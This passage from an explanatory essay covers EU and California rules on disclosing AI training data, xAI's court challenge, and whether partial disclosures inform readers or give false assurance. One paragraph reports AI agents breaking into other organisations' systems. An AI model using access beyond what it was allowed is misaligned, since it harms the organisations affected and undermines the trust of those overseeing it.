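The European Commission has much stronger powers than the FDA had over those labels. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

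The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright. It is less clear how much the AI Office is doing about training summaries. One Spanish technology site reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that some of the requests were aimed particularly at developers that hadn't published a summary.

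The better-documented requests, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The AI Office had already judged the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

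By early December 2026, there were no reports of a fine over a training summary. The rules for imposing fines were still in draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Staffing may be another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. That is enough to read 80 summaries and notice which ones are missing or vague. Checking whether they are true would take much longer, because someone would have to compare each one with the developer's own records.

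### xAI's challenge to California's law

California's law on training data has no penalties of its own and doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to disclose little, because a detailed disclosure could help copyright holders sue for much more.

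In December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. It made three constitutional arguments:

- **Trade secrets.** Its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors don't know about it, so forcing xAI to reveal it would take private property without compensation.
- **Free speech.** The law compels xAI to speak about how it builds its models.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define terms such as "dataset", and its list of twelve items is not exhaustive, so a company can't tell when it has disclosed enough.

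Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms and hadn't shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

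xAI's free speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech because they help people decide which product to use. American governments can regulate commercial speech more freely than other kinds. xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training data. Bernal found this hard to believe, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech with fuller evidence.

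Whether xAI was right about consumers depends on what they want to evaluate. A truthful summary could help someone who objects to training on personal data choose between two chatbots, but it would tell them very little about which one gives better advice about an old washing machine. California's lawyers argue for both uses, contending that summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The experiments with known training data support the claim about comparing systems much better than the claim about biases and limitations.

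xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason to compel speech, as MLex reported in *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is compatible with its claim that consumers would learn nothing useful, because a rival with a team of engineers can do more with a list of sources than a customer can. But xAI has also published a training summary in the EU, where the official form calls for the top 10% of web domains. It is hard to see how a high-level summary in California would give away much more.

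California replied that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret that xAI would have to publish. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the law stays in force in the meantime.

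### Who reads the documents

The two sides in court disagree about what readers could do with a summary, but there is little direct evidence of what readers actually do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, lists among the likely readers artists who want to know whether developers paid for training data, parents, financial advisers, and people who buy software for regulated industries. They all have good reasons to be interested, but the brief also compares the law to an ingredient label, and people don't necessarily read labels even when they have a reason to.

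In one of the few experiments, part of the 2024 study of Hugging Face model cards, researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately. This suggests that documentation can make a model more attractive, but it doesn't show that people read the section on training data or chose a more suitable model as a result.

Evidence from other fields is discouraging. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending, and privacy policies, which contain more than consumers can absorb. They add that readers can pressure companies only if an alternative exists. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, someone who objects to this has no comparable model to switch to.

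They therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities that can interpret them for everyone else. This already happens to some extent. Adhikesaven and colleagues discovered from scattered public documents that NVIDIA had trained a model on data derived from one of its headline tests. Few customers would have found this themselves, but anyone who compares models by their test scores can benefit from knowing it.

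Safety researchers could use a summary in a similar way. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer is transparent about its data. Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a summary entry reporting such a removal would help predict what a model knows. But a developer could report removing the material after using a filter that missed most of it, so researchers would still need to test the model.

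Component lists are most clearly useful to their readers in computer security, partly because a program can search a list for a flawed component without anyone having to understand the rest. The same kind of search would work for a compromised upstream model, provided the list included it.

### Partial lists and false assurance

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control nearly all the information about how their models are made and work, and that disclosure laws like California's can loosen that control. Supporters of these laws don't claim that a high-level summary reveals everything, but on this view a partial list is better than none because it gives people a starting point. An illustrator who learns that a developer collected images from a particular website in 2024 still doesn't know whether the data included their drawings, but knows where to look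 and what to ask.

A partial list also contains claims that others can later prove false. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that a version of Pythia was trained on a different dataset from the one its developers had documented. They could show this only because the developers had named a dataset.

Readers may mistake a partial list for a full one. Shen and colleagues cite an argument about "transparency-washing", in which disclosure can serve large technology companies by giving an illusion of change. Signatures could make this worse, because an AIBOM that passes its format check and has a valid signature looks authoritative even if nearly all its fields about training contain placeholder text. Enforcing disclosure also takes staff and money that an agency could use against more harmful conduct.

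Marking the gaps partly addresses this worry. If the shop's AIBOM followed CISA's rule for software and marked pretraining data as "withheld by the developer", the owner could ask for the information or choose a supplier that provides it. If the field held only a vague description, the owner might reasonably think the question had been answered.

An owner who sees that the field is marked empty has a reason to test the chatbot on twenty old error codes before letting customers rely on it. But marked gaps don't help an owner who never opens the file, and they can't cover dependencies the author doesn't know about, such as an upstream model three steps back.
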